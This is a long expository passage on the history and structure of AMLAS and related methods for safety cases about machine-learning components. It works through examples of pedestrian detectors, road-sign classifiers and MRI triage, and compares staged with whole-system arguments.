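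No useful classifier can meet this requirement if it is read literally. If an image that the component labels as a stop sign is changed in tiny steps into one that it labels as a tree, the label has to change at some step, and the images just before and after that step are almost identical. Ashmore and colleagues explain that the proofs guarantee a constant answer only in a region around a chosen input. A workable requirement would have to specify the inputs and the size of the change.

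The last stage, model deployment, gets a much shorter treatment. The team connects the model to its sensors, protects the rest of the system from wrong outputs, monitors the component in service and controls any updates. Monitoring covers the model's inputs, outputs and internal workings, and the environment, in case an assumption about it stops being true.

As the team completes each stage, it adds the relevant evidence and confidence arguments to the safety case. Picardi and colleagues point out that the case can therefore grow during development, an idea that became central to AMLAS.

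### From a scratched lens to evidence

In its original form, the paper's most complete example of a requirement is that small scratches on a camera lens should not affect classification accuracy too much. An engineer can understand this, but nobody can test it without knowing what counts as "small" or "too much".

The desideratum is robustness, because the training data would otherwise come mostly from clean lenses. The ML requirement replaces both vague terms with numbers. Accuracy must be at least 0.98 when the lens has a scratch of up to 1 mm.

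As evidence, the developers added artificial scratches to the training images and tested the model on pictures taken with a real lens that they had scratched in a laboratory. This combination is sensible because a model trained on artificial scratches might learn only what those look like and then do badly on real ones. The survey had listed the realism of artificial data as an open challenge, and testing with real scratches is a direct way to check it in this case.

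The example also fits the general confidence pattern. The artefact is the model, the desideratum is robustness, and the activities are augmenting the training data and testing with the scratched lens. The completed confidence argument attaches to the assurance claim point for the model.

A reviewer would still have several questions:

- The paper gives no reason for choosing 1 mm or 0.98. A safety engineer would have to derive both from what happens to the car when the component makes a mistake.
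- The requirement does not specify where the scratch is. One in the middle of the lens may do more harm than one at the edge.
- Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, so the 2% that the requirement permits could all be adults whom the model mistakes for trees. The neighbouring example about adults, children and trees is there precisely because such mistakes differ.
- The evidence describes how the developers made the data, but includes no measured accuracy.

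Even if the model made no mistakes, the testers would need 149 independent images to be 95% confident that its accuracy was at least 0.98. If they took all 149 through the same scratched lens, they would learn little about how the model performs with other scratches.

These gaps are understandable in an eight-page paper, where the example takes up a few lines of a table. The example still leads a developer from a vague safety concern to a specific experiment, which the 2019 pattern could not do. Because each step is written down, a reviewer can also see where to object.

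### The development log

Developers often train models by trial and error, changing the structure or a hyperparameter by hand and keeping the change if the score improves. Picardi and colleagues consider this unacceptable for safety-related systems unless the developers document it, and they introduce a development log for doing so.

For each round of training, the developers record what they changed, which problem in the latest performance report they were trying to solve, and why they chose that solution. For example, they might record that the model was overfitting and that they introduced dropout, which ignores a random selection of the network's neurons at each training step. Software developers routinely record changes to their code with version control, but according to Picardi and colleagues most machine learning projects had nothing similar.

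In everyday work, new team members can use the log to learn from failed experiments instead of repeating them. The log also provides evidence for the confidence argument about the model. With such a log, a reviewer of the retinal system could have looked up the missing experiments on overfitting.

A log can't show that a decision was right, and developers who fill it in at the end of a project can present a lucky guess as a planned choice. The assurance team examines the log during development, which should make this harder. The log is still part of the method in the 2025 version of AMLAS, where it is the evidence for three separate claims, about the type of model, its parameters and the development process.

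### Data that the developers never see

The process uses the same three sets of data as AMLAS: development, internal test and verification. The developers work with the first two while the assurance team collects the verification data. The assurance team doesn't share that data until the developers have a final model, so they can't choose a model to suit it. Ashmore and colleagues had already recommended a separate verification set, which an independent team could use. Picardi and colleagues made it a firm rule that the developers may not see this set while they are still working on the model.

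They also want the assurance team to collect different kinds of examples. The team should think like an opponent and look for rare and difficult cases, such as a stop sign half hidden by a branch at dusk. If it can't find enough of these, it can create them by altering ordinary images.

The verification data should confirm that the earlier results hold for new images, but they should also include an unusual number of hard cases, and these two aims can conflict. Suppose a detector finds 99% of signs in clear weather and 80% in fog, and half the verification images show fog. Its overall score would be 89.5%. If only one frame in 50 on real roads shows fog, it would find about 98.6% of signs there. A single overall score would therefore mean very little, but the assurance team can avoid confusion by reporting each condition separately.

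The verification data is also hard to keep secret when a model fails, because the developers need to know what went wrong. They can learn something about the data from a report that the model misses half-hidden signs at dusk. After several rounds, they may have adapted the model to the hidden images without seeing any of them. Picardi and colleagues expect repeated cycles but do not say when the assurance team should collect new data. A cautious team would probably keep some images back for the last test.

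### What the paper left open

Picardi and colleagues say that deployment needs further research and will be the focus of much of their future work. The paper gives no examples of deployment requirements, and the six assurance claim points do not cover that stage. The paper also excludes models that keep learning in service, which Picardi and colleagues do not expect in safety-critical systems for the time being.

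The process focuses on producing and verifying a model, but the model's safety also depends on the equipment around it. Picardi and colleagues mention the availability and performance of sensors, and whether the system has a backup. Their example is medical scanning, where a different scanner can greatly change how well a model works, as it had with the retinal system.

They had also not finished evaluating the process, and were working on this with industrial partners in healthcare, the car industry and manufacturing. Part of the work was laboratory experiments, largely on historical and artificial data. In pilot applications, the model would run alongside conventional technology and human decision-makers so that people could compare the results. The paper reports no findings from the experiments or the pilots, so in early 2020 there was no published evidence that following the process led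 to better safety arguments or safer components.

The most important gap was at the beginning of the process. The top claim depends entirely on the ML safety requirements, and Picardi and colleagues admit that how to generate them "remains an open challenge". They say these should come from a rigorous analysis of hazards and risks across the whole system that also considers how new the application is and how much autonomy the system has. But requirements elicitation and deployment are the only two of the five stages without worked examples. The process therefore needs numbers like those in the scratched-lens requirement but can't yet produce them.

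A year later, Hawkins and colleagues gave this problem much more space in AMLAS. They split the work into two stages, one to establish what the system needs from the component and one to translate those needs into requirements on the model.

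## Writing the first AMLAS guidance, 2020 to 2021

The process that the York group presented in February 2020 had no worked example of how to derive a model's requirements from the dangers of the system around it. Later that year, *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) provided one for a self-driving car. Lydia Gauerhof and Yuki Hagiwara were researchers at Bosch. The other four authors, Hawkins, Picardi, Paterson and Habli, all went on to write AMLAS, where they reused the crossing as a running example.

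### A car approaching a crossing

The car drives itself on British roads, in daylight and in varying weather. For simplicity, the example assumes that people cross the road only at the crossing. The car must stop there if a pedestrian is crossing. The example leaves out the opposite requirement, that the car should not stop unnecessarily.

A camera above the rear-view mirror records 30 frames a second, and a neural network draws a box around each pedestrian it detects. Gauerhof and colleagues require this network to identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres away from it. "Close" means within one metre, and they treat everyone that close as about to cross, so the car will sometimes stop for someone who is only standing there.

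The 50 metres is the paper's rough estimate of the car's stopping distance, assuming a top speed of 60 km/h and comfortable braking on a damp road that slows the car by about 20 km/h every second. On those figures, the car would stop in three seconds and 25 metres, because its average speed while braking is 30 km/h. The other 25 metres would give the car 1.5 seconds to detect the pedestrian and decide to brake, but the paper doesn't include that step. If the estimate is a mistake, it is on the safe side.

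Two further requirements set how well the detector must perform. It must not miss a pedestrian in more than one frame out of five, because the next component in the car ignores a change that lasts for a single frame. It must also place each pedestrian within 50 cm of their true position, which the authors consider a sufficient safety margin. It must meet both requirements in all the conditions the car is intended for, and despite certain faults, such as a scratched lens.

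Fourteen requirements on the data follow, grouped under the York survey's four desiderata for data. Some trace back to a single requirement on the detector. For example, testers can check the 50 cm limit only if the labels in their images are accurate. If a label box leaves out a pedestrian's outstretched arm, a detector can match the label closely and still be more than 50 cm out. The boxes must therefore contain the whole pedestrian. A box much larger than the pedestrian would also meet this requirement, so another requires each box to be at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest one that fits.

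Gauerhof and colleagues then compared these requirements with JAAD, a public collection of videos filmed from cars in North America and Eastern Europe. They judged that it clearly satisfied only two of the fourteen, those on image format and camera position. JAAD had no British locations, and so no pelican crossings, where pedestrians press a button to stop the traffic. It also had no fog, no one running and no one carrying an umbrella. Most of the pedestrians were very close to the car, although the main requirement was about detecting them from 50 metres away.

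The authors trained a network on JAAD anyway and calculated its log-average miss rate, which is the share of pedestrians the network misses, averaged over settings that allow more or fewer false alarms. The rate was 29.03% for pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall, 46.78% for those between 50 and 75 pixels tall, who are generally farther away, and 7.96% for those between 100 and 200 pixels tall in plain view.

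These rates don't test the 50-metre requirement directly, because they are grouped by the pedestrians' height in the image and not by distance. The authors could not test the one-in-five rule or the effect of a worn lens, and they report no result for the 50 cm limit. For the smallest pedestrians in plain view, the miss rate was lower in snow (39.30%) than overall. Snow may make dark clothes stand out, or the snowy scenes may have been easier for some other reason. It is impossible to tell which from these images, because they came from only five locations, and most came from just one.

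The detector was too poor to use in a car, and the authors had not expected a public data set to be sufficient. They wanted to show the value of written requirements, and the study does this fairly convincingly. A developer can see from a 29% miss rate that the network is bad, but could also get an excellent miss rate on JAAD without noticing that the data set contained no pelican crossings. The study covered only the data and model learning, and left verification and deployment for later.

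### From 50 metres to 5 pixels

In version 1 of AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues repeat the 50-metre requirement as their example of an allocated safety requirement. They then translate it into requirements that developers can measure on a model:

- Every box is at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole pedestrian.
- The position is within 5 pixels of the true position in each frame.
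- The component identifies any person in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93.
- The component performs as required across a defined range of lighting conditions.
- It identifies people whatever their pose.

The 10% limit was a requirement on the labels in the data in the 2020 study, but here it applies to the model's output. Hawkins and colleagues cite that study beside the 5 pixels and the 0.93, but neither figure appears in it, and they don't explain how they got these figures.

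The error in centimetres that a pixel limit allows depends on distance. Suppose the camera's image is 1,280 pixels wide and covers 40 metres of the scene at a distance of 50 metres. Five pixels there correspond to about 16 cm, well within the old limit of 50 cm. At 10 metres they correspond to about 3 cm, which is far stricter than necessary. These figures cover only sideways errors. An error of a few pixels up or down could place a distant pedestrian several metres too near or too far along the road.

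The accuracy figure doesn't replace the one-in-five rule either. If a detector misses a pedestrian in 7% of frames, and the misses are independent, it will miss two or more frames in about 4% of runs of five. Real misses tend to cluster, because whatever hides a person in one frame usually hides them in the next, so some pedestrians would go undetected for much longer.

AMLAS uses its examples to clarify the guidance, not to recommend values, so readers shouldn't expect a full derivation of the numbers. But people do reuse such numbers. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built an emergency braking system that runs in a simulator and took the system's 93% accuracy threshold from this AMLAS example. They adapted their other performance requirements from the 2020 study, including a rule about misses in five consecutive frames, so they did not rely on the accuracy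 figure alone.

### Six stages and seventeen activities

The patterns of February 2020 later "turned into AMLAS", as Borg and colleagues put it, after substantial changes. The guidance added a scoping stage before the five existing stages. It also gave each stage its own argument pattern, whereas the workshop paper had offered one main pattern and one general template for confidence arguments. The deployment stage, which had been little more than a sketch, now had an argument and a set of examples.

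Scoping may have been a late addition. Three cross-references in version 1 still fit the five-stage numbering. They put model development in Stage 3, model verification in Stage 4 and testing of the integrated component in Stage 5, but in the published document these are Stages 4, 5 and 6.

Version 1 divides the work into 17 numbered activities. It also gives a letter to each artefact that an activity uses or produces. The letters run from A to Z and then from AA to HH, which makes 34 artefacts. The stages work as follows:

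1. Scoping starts from the system's safety requirements and from descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the ML component. Engineers use these to decide which safety requirements to allocate to the component. If another part of the system can catch the component's mistakes, they may ask less of it.
2. The requirements stage takes the allocated requirements and turns them into ML safety requirements, which must always cover both performance and robustness. Experts then review these, or engineers simulate a system that obeys them, to check that they keep the original intent. The team records the results.
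3. Data management begins with the ML safety requirements. The team derives data requirements from them and writes a report to justify these. It then produces the development, internal test and verification data, with a log of how it made them and the results of checking them.
4. For model learning, developers use the ML safety requirements and the first two data sets. They produce a model, its internal test results and a development log.
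5. Verification takes the finished model, the ML safety requirements and the data that the developers have not seen. People sufficiently independent of the developers carry out at least one test or mathematical proof for every requirement. They produce the results and a log of what they did and why.
6. Deployment needs the model, the system's safety requirements, the descriptions of the system and its surroundings, and a set of scenarios from real use. Engineers connect the model to the rest of the system and test the combination. They produce the test results and a log of the wrong inputs and outputs that the system must be able to handle.

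Each stage also takes its argument pattern as an input and produces a completed argument. A team therefore brings five artefacts (the system's safety requirements, the three descriptions and the scenarios), takes six patterns from the guidance, and produces the other 23. Borg and colleagues listed where to find all 34 artefacts for their braking system, and concluded that even a component with a very restricted use leads to a large safety case.

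As in the earlier process, the team may have to return to a previous stage after a bad result, and can now go back as far as the ML safety requirements.

Much of the guidance is more specific than the workshop paper. To explain completeness, Hawkins and colleagues describe a detector for 43 classes of road sign. Combining these with seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of occlusion gives 16,856 combinations. A systematic check might show that the data contain no half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. Hawkins and colleagues accept that most practical data sets will have such gaps, and ask the team to explain why each gap does not matter.

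This allowance could be misused. Version 1 uses JAAD again, as an example of development data with a limited range of crossings. It states that the team may need to justify the data's relevance, whereas in 2020 the data set had failed. A good justification might show that the model does not distinguish a missing type of crossing from one in the data, but a list of completed artefacts would show little difference between a good justification and a poor one.

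Version 1 is more careful about mathematical proof than the workshop paper, which set an impossible requirement about small changes to any input. Hawkins and colleagues warn that even a proof limited to the region around one chosen input may mean little to an engineer. A proof that the network's answer stays the same when pixel values change by less than 0.06 gives almost no indication of how well the network will perform in rain.

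### How the six arguments connect

With the GSN symbols left out and the wording simplified, the main argument has this structure:

- The component meets its allocated safety requirements in the defined environment.
  - The model, as developed, meets the allocated requirements.
    - The ML safety requirements are a valid translation of the allocated ones.
    - The model meets the ML safety requirements.
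      - It meets each performance requirement.
      - It meets each robustness requirement.
  - The component still meets the allocated requirements after deployment.
    - It meets them once engineers have integrated it into the system.
    - It goes on meeting them throughout operation.

The top claim is part of the scoping argument, and it is the one that the safety case for the whole car can use. It explicitly assumes that the system's engineers allocated the right requirements. If 50 metres is too short, everything beneath the top claim can be true and the car can still hit someone. Version 1 leaves it to the safety case for the whole system to support that assumption.

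The requirements argument starts with the claim about the model as developed. For the crossing, its first branch would have to show that 5 pixels and 0.93 keep the intent of "in their correct position". The second branch divides into one claim for each ML safety requirement, and each of these claims is the top of a separate verification argument. In an example from the University of York's *AMLAS Tool V1 User guide* (2022), written for a later software tool, a team with two performance requirements and three robustness requirements must complete five verification arguments.

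The verification argument for the 5-pixel requirement would use test results, a proof or both as evidence. It would also include the claims that the test data were sufficient, that the test equipment was representative of the car's and that the verification was independent of the development. If the detector were within 5 pixels in every test image, but all the images showed people less than 20 metres away, the claim that the test data were sufficient would have no support.

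The data and learning arguments attach at assurance claim points next to the claim that the model meets the ML safety requirements. The data argument covers all three data sets. One branch covers whether the data requirements are good enough, and the other covers whether the data meet them for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. The learning argument is that the model passed its internal tests and that its type, parameters and development process were appropriate.

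Hawkins and colleagues also make a weaker claim about the data than the one in the 2020 template. They write that data alone can't guarantee a safe model, so the team only has to show that the data make it possible to develop one.

A reviewer who followed the claim point to the data argument would have found nothing to show that the JAAD data were relevant to British crossings. The main argument might still have looked complete if the detector trained on those data had passed every test.

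Version 1 uses claim points more loosely than before. The February 2020 pattern had six, including one for the ML safety requirements and one for the verification evidence. Version 1 puts claims about both in the main argument. The strict rule that Hawkins and his co-authors had proposed in 2011 would put a claim that the testers were independent into a confidence argument, because it is about the evidence and not about the car. In an AMLAS safety case, the reasons for trusting the training data are separate from the main argument, but many of the reasons for trusting the tests are part of it.

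The deployment argument is the other branch under the top claim. Its integration half relies on tests of the whole system in realistic scenarios and, where engineers use a simulator, on a claim that the simulator is realistic enough. The operation half requires a system that can detect the model's mistakes and respond safely. For example, a pedestrian who passes behind an obstacle may briefly disappear from the detector's output. The car can ignore a gap of a few frames because people don't disappear in reality.

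In another example, the model needs to be only 80% accurate, and the car accepts the majority result from several frames. With five frames and independent errors, the majority would be correct about 94% of the time. But errors in consecutive frames are far from independent, so the real benefit would be smaller, and the team would need to measure it on real driving sequences.

Version 1 leaves undeveloped three claims that a complete safety case would need: that the test equipment is representative, that a mathematical model used for a proof matches the real network, and that the component's record in service shows it to be safe. For the last claim, it refers readers to the Body of Knowledge.

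### Review and launch

Before publication, twelve visiting fellows and colleagues of the programme reviewed a draft, and Hawkins and colleagues thank them by name in an afterword:

| Field | Reviewers |
|---|---|
| Defence research | Rob Ashmore and Alec Banks of the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory |
| Cars | Lydia Gauerhof of Bosch, Jelena Frtunikj of Argo AI, and Roger Rivett, retired from Jaguar Land Rover |
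| Health and human factors | Sean White of NHS Digital, Farah Magrabi of Macquarie University and Mark Sujan of Human Factors Everywhere |
| Other research and consultancy | Simon Burton of the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, Simon Smith of the technology company CACI, and Simos Gerasimou and Mike Parsons of York |

The list of reviewers covers several industries, which suited guidance meant for all of them, but it was not an independent panel. Ashmore had co-written the 2019 survey, Burton and Gauerhof had written earlier papers with the York group, and two reviewers worked at York. None of the reviewers came from a body that approves cars, aircraft or medical devices for use.

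The afterword also acknowledges the programme's two funders, the Foundation and the university. The authors planned to validate the process "in the coming months" through case studies in different fields and add these to the document. By February 2021, experts had reviewed AMLAS and it had been partially tried on pedestrian detection, but nobody had published a complete application of it.

The University of York announced the guidance on its website on 4 February 2021 and offered it as a free download. The licence lets anyone copy and share the document but not distribute altered versions. In the announcement, Habli said "you can't assure the safety of your system" without a compelling argument about the model to feed into the system's safety case.

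Some later accounts give the wrong year for the launch of AMLAS. The University of York's current web page on the method, *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, refers to it "launching in 2022", but the 2021 announcement and the date on the document's cover show that this is a mistake. The error may come from a second round of publicity in 2022, when Silicon Republic's *How scientists are trying to make autonomous tech safer* presented AMLAS as new guidance in April and York released the software tool in May.

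An undated article in The Engineer, *AMLAS strengthen safety case of ML for autonomous systems*, quotes Hawkins as calling the existing approach to safety in autonomous technologies "haphazard". It also describes a project in which the programme was using AMLAS with NHS Digital, the British Standards Institution and Human Factors Everywhere to help manufacturers of ML healthcare tools meet regulatory requirements. Two of the three organisations had supplied reviewers for the draft.

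By then there was a version 1.1. The University of York built the tool, an add-in for the diagram program Microsoft Visio, to follow that version. York did not explain in the user guide how version 1.1 differed from version 1, and does not seem to have published a list of changes. The changes were probably small, because the tool has the same six stages, and nearly all the artefact letters and argument elements in the guide match those of February 2021. The one visible difference is in the verification argument, where evidence item Sn5.4 refers to verification results instead of the verification log. That could be a correction in version 1.1 or a quirk of the tool.

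## Why the argument covers one component and is built in stages

The York group describes the component boundary and the stages in version 1 of AMLAS and in the papers before and after it, and gives reasons for some of these choices. But it does not seem to have published a comparison of a staged argument with a single undivided one, or an explanation of why it rejected the alternatives. Some of the reasons below are therefore the group's own, and others are inferences from how the method works.

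### The boundary around the component

One stated reason for covering a single component is that companies that build cars and aircraft already have a process for finding the whole system's hazards and deciding how much risk is acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues take the results of that process as an input, and they expect the system's safety requirements to come from domain experts or regulations. They also warn against using AMLAS in isolation from other standards, such as ARP4754A, which covers the development of civil aircraft. They write that whether the system's engineers allocated the right requirements is "outside of the scope of the ML safety assurance argument".

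This probably also avoids a problem that the authors do not mention. If the ML team did its own hazard analysis, the company might end up with two that disagreed.

Paterson and colleagues' second reason is that a safety claim has no meaning without a particular system, role, environment and set of hazards. One example in version 1 is models that predict which COVID-19 patients in intensive care will die. Admission criteria for intensive care differ between hospitals and change with the number of free beds. When beds are scarce, a hospital might admit only the sickest patients, and a model that worked well a month earlier would then be used on a different group of patients.

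AMLAS can argue about a single component and still treat safety as a property of systems, because its top claim is only that the component meets certain requirements, which other engineers have derived from the dangers of the system. Bloomfield and his co-authors at the consultancy Adelard, who took a different route from York's, also describe safety as a property of systems.

Limiting the argument to one component also helps the method work in different industries. A car and a hospital scanner have different regulators and few hazards in common, but the teams developing them both label images, train a network and hold back data for testing. York could therefore write one set of patterns for both by leaving the hazards to others. In 2020, Picardi and colleagues had tried their patterns only on medical diagnosis and driving, but they described the underlying principles as domain independent.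 They did not give use across industries as a reason for limiting the argument to a component, so that connection is a strong inference.

Only the form of the claim carries over between systems. If a manufacturer moved the stop-sign detector from a car to a lorry with twice the stopping distance, the detector would need a new allocated requirement and a new argument.

Limiting the argument to one component may also have been practical. In early 2020, the Adelard group described building a safety case for a whole autonomous vehicle as an open problem. Six people at a university could hope to finish a case for one component.

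### The division into stages

Paterson and colleagues explain that ML development includes activities that ordinary software development does not, such as augmenting data and choosing hyperparameters, so a method for assuring ML must address each one explicitly. Picardi and colleagues add that developers should carry out the stages in order because each one makes failure in the next less likely.

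These reasons explain why the work is divided, but not why the argument is. A team could follow all six stages, keep the evidence in a folder and write one long argument at the end. Most of the reasons for dividing the argument are inferences.

One reason for building the argument in stages is that the evidence appears at different times and comes from different people. In the stop-sign project, the car's safety engineers might settle on 80 metres months before anyone has an image to label. Labellers, ML developers, testers and the engineers who install the component then add their own evidence. Anyone who wrote the whole argument at the end would have to find out why, for example, the labellers had rejected a third of the images, and some of the labellers might have left by then. In AMLAS, people instead fill in each stage's argument pattern at the end of that stage, using the documents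 they have just produced.

Picardi and colleagues note that the safety case can grow during development, which can save time. Suppose collecting data takes three months, training a model takes one and verifying it takes two. If the team notices while writing the data argument that it has too few images taken at night, it may need another three months. If it notices only after verification, it may have to repeat all three steps, which takes six months.

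York also wanted the people who assure a component to be independent of those who develop it. Version 1 makes the degree of independence depend on how critical the model is. For a less critical model, taking the development and verification data from different hospitals may be enough. A more critical model may need separate teams or even separate organisations.

A company could arrange all of this and still write an undivided argument. Staging makes it easier because the developers hand over a finished model at a fixed point, and because the verification argument includes a specific claim that the testers were independent. The authors say they prefer independence but do not give it as a reason for dividing the argument.

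Habit probably played a part as well. York researchers had been dividing safety cases into modules since 2001 and separating confidence arguments from safety arguments since 2011, so another division would have seemed natural to them.

Dividing the argument into stages adds work, since a team must fill in at least six patterns and track 34 artefacts. For a simple component with little influence on safety, a single argument of a few pages might be easier to write and check.

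### An invented example: the fifth scanner

The following example is invented, but it starts from a requirement in Picardi and colleagues' 2020 paper that data come from all four models of MRI machine in UK hospitals.

A hospital uses an ML component to flag MRI scans that need urgent attention. A radiologist reads the flagged scans on the same day and the others within two weeks. The allocated safety requirement is that the component flag at least 98% of urgent scans. The hospital has scanners of models A, B, C and D, and now buys a model E.

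The existing argument doesn't cover the new machine. For a similar system that screens X-ray images for cancer, Hawkins and colleagues say the component's description must define which types of imaging device are allowed. If the hospital's description does this, anyone who checks it will see that the component isn't approved for model E.

The developers begin by trying the existing model on some scans from the new machine. The amount of work after that depends on the result:

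| Stage | If the existing model works on scanner E | If the developers have to retrain it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Add E to the descriptions and check that 98% is still the right requirement | The same |
| ML safety requirements | Add E to the conditions that the model must handle, and review the change | The same |
| Data | Collect, label and check test scans from E | Collect training scans from E as well |
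| Learning | Add the internal test results for E | Write a new argument for the new model |
| Verification | Test the model on unseen scans from E | Test the new model on unseen scans from all five scanners |
| Deployment | Connect E and test the system with it | Repeat the integration tests for all five scanners |

The hospital has to revise all six arguments in either case, but the stages make it easier to see what can stay. For example, the evidence that specialists labelled the old scans accurately is still good, because those scans haven't changed.

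Retraining is a realistic possibility, since the retinal system had needed it for a second make of scanner.

Suppose the original verification data included 150 urgent scans from each of the four scanners, and the model flagged all 600. With no misses in 150 scans, the testers could be 95% confident that the model's miss rate on each scanner was below 2%. If the existing model works on scanner E, they need another 150 urgent scans from E to reach the same confidence. If the developers retrain the model, the testers must also retest it on the original 600, because a new model can fail on scans that the old one handled correctly.

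They must also report the results for each scanner separately. If the new model missed 10 of the 150 urgent scans from E and no others, its miss rate would be 6.7% on the new machine but 1.3% overall.

If the argument were undivided, an assessor might find a claim such as, "Urgent patients are treated in time because the component was trained on scans from the machines in use, it flags 98% of urgent scans, and a radiologist reads every scan within two weeks." The new scanner would cast doubt on the first reason and possibly on the second. The assessor couldn't tell whether the radiologist was there to compensate for limited training data or for another purpose, so they would have to reassess the whole claim. They would also have to search the rest of the document for other claims that relied on there being four scanner models.

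That comparison is a little unfair, because the undivided argument is also badly written. With a careful GSN diagram of it, the assessor could start at the claim about training data and follow the links upwards, as Kelly and McDermid had recommended for any safety case. AMLAS makes good structure more likely, but a careful author can achieve it without stages.

An undivided argument can also have an advantage. Suppose scanner E is twice as fast as the others. The hospital scans more patients, the radiologists fall behind, and patients without a flag wait four weeks instead of two. Each missed case now does more harm, so 98% may no longer be enough. An assessor who reads about the scanners and the waiting times in the same argument has a fair chance of noticing this. In AMLAS, the question comes up during scoping, but the hospital has to answer it through its own safety process.

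### Starting from the whole vehicle

TIGARS, another project with money from the York programme, was a partnership between Adelard; City, University of London; two Japanese universities; and the Japanese company Witz. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) outlines the project's argument, which starts with claims about an experimental vehicle and its social setting, rather than about a single component, and works down to evidence about a sensor that uses ML.

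They recommend starting even higher, with the service the vehicles provide. A vehicle with a serious fault can usually reach safety by stopping at the side of the road, but the people who depend on it still need transport. One risk they mention is that a whole city might lose its transport services. For example, a faulty software update could stop every vehicle at once. An argument about a single component or a single vehicle would have no obvious place for this risk.

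The TIGARS partners had another good reason to look beyond the component, because they concluded that existing methods for verifying ML components were not mature enough to support claims about how those components would behave. If they were right, a detailed argument about a detector might never be convincing, and it would be better to design the vehicle so that less depended on the detector.

They suggest adding a safety monitor, a simpler system that takes over when something seems wrong. It can check for conditions in which the component is known to perform poorly, such as bad weather, for unusual activity inside the component, or for outputs outside set limits. Its response can be as simple as slowing the vehicle to a stop. Only the people who design the whole vehicle can decide to include a monitor. If there already is one, AMLAS allows a less demanding requirement on the component.

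A monitor can provide less protection than it appears to, though. If a detector and its monitor each miss one pedestrian in 100, and their failures are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian only one time in 10,000. If both fail mainly in fog, the figure could be close to one in 100. Bloomfield and colleagues warn designers not to assume independence.

The second part of the report, also by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), describes tests of a self-driving golf cart, first in a computer simulation and then on rollers in a laboratory. The cart used a neural network to detect people and vehicles, a stereo camera to estimate distances, and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

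Three problems appeared only in the laboratory. The network often failed to recognise a picture of a car printed on a panel, and in many cases it classified the panel as a bed. After a single instruction to brake, the cart couldn't speed up again until it had stopped completely. The lidar, which was part of the safety monitor, sometimes missed obstacles in the camera's blind spot or misjudged their distance.

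The researchers also found inconsistencies when they combined the network's detections with the camera's distances. An object at a fixed, safe distance sometimes registered as too close, which triggered an instruction to brake. Under the braking rule, one bad distance estimate could stop the cart unnecessarily. The researchers proposed that the cart brake only after several consecutive instructions.

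These tests show little about how the cart would behave on a road. The researchers had to scale down speeds and distances to fit a small laboratory, which may have made the distance estimates worse. The network probably detected a bed because the printed car had a lot of white space around it. But the needless stops are a good example of a fault that is hard to find by testing one part at a time.

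Four of the TIGARS authors and Luke Hinde of Adelard developed the approach further for the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* with two main uses in mind, a vehicle that carries equipment over fairly easy ground and a surveillance drone. The final version is dated 26 February 2021, about three weeks after York announced AMLAS. Its distribution list includes Alec Banks, one of the reviewers of the AMLAS draft, so at least one person was in contact with both groups.

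Their top claim is that the system is acceptably safe, which they support with three others:

- The requirements cover all the behaviour needed for safety.
- The system meets the requirements when it enters service.
- It will continue to meet them.

The templates cover the requirements, hazard analysis, a safety monitor, an ML sensor and later changes to the system. They use a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence, which is similar to GSN.

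The templates' greatest advantage over AMLAS is that they include an argument for the requirements. A developer using them has to show that the requirements are well defined, complete, valid and feasible. Feasibility matters because a safety engineer might ask for something nobody can build, such as a detector that never misses a pedestrian. Bloomfield and colleagues also point out that conventional parts may have to compensate for the weaknesses of ML parts, and so may need more complex requirements than usual. An argument confined to the ML component would not cover those requirements.

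They also ask authors to write down and answer defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be wrong or poorly supported. There are two types. Take the claim that the hospital's system works on every scanner in use. A test that showed many missed cases on scanner E would be a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to think the claim is false. If nobody had tested scanner E, that would be an undercutting defeater, which is only a reason to doubt the claim. A cautious author might have listed the possibility of a new scanner as a defeater before the hospital bought one.

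Searching for defeaters addresses confirmation bias more directly than anything in the AMLAS patterns. Under AMLAS, testers are meant to try to break the model and authors are meant to explain uncertainties, but the patterns have no separate element for objections.

In 2025, Paterson and colleagues criticised Bloomfield and colleagues, among others, for not explaining how to link development and assurance activities to the structure of the safety case. The criticism is largely fair, since Bloomfield and colleagues compare their templates to scaffolding and deliberately leave much of the thinking to the user. AMLAS is far more helpful to a developer who wants to know what to do next and which document to produce.

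Paterson and colleagues also cite the templates as an example of work that addresses the whole system but not the details of its ML parts. That criticism is overstated, because the templates include a chapter on an ML sensor, with sections of the argument on the adequacy of the data and the training process, and another chapter on measuring performance. Among other gaps, Bloomfield and colleagues themselves note that the templates do not fully cover how people, AI and conventional software work together, or the software and hardware platforms on which ML runs.

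Bloomfield and colleagues also divided their argument into parts, in both TIGARS and the 2021 templates, so they and the AMLAS team differed mainly over where to start and which parts to work out in detail. Nobody could yet say which choice led to safer systems. Bloomfield and colleagues planned to apply their templates to a particular vehicle as a next step, and AMLAS had no complete published application.

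### Objectives without a set argument

*Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (SCSC, 2020; document SCSC-153A) lists outcomes that developers should show they have achieved, such as "Data is acquired and controlled appropriately". The SCSC working group did not tie the list to any particular development process, lifecycle or form of safety argument, and left developers to decide how to structure the argument.

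The first edition, in 2019, covered only what the group calls the computation level. The 2020 edition has three levels, which the group illustrates with a medical system:

- The computation level is about preventing faults in the part that turns an input into an output, such as software that classifies an image as benign or malignant.
- The architecture level is about tolerating faults, for example by checking the integrity of each image or by using several classifiers.
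- The platform level is about what the whole application should do. The application may include patient records, a scanner and communication networks as well as the software that makes decisions.

With the fifth scanner, the hospital would therefore have reasons to look at its training data, its image checks and the equipment around them.

This approach suits a company that already has a good development process and a safety case, which it can compare with the objectives to fill any gaps without reorganising everything. A company that uses AMLAS can do the same. Hawkins and colleagues list SCSC-153A among the guidance that readers should use alongside theirs, and the University of York later recommended the next edition to readers of its guidance on whole systems.

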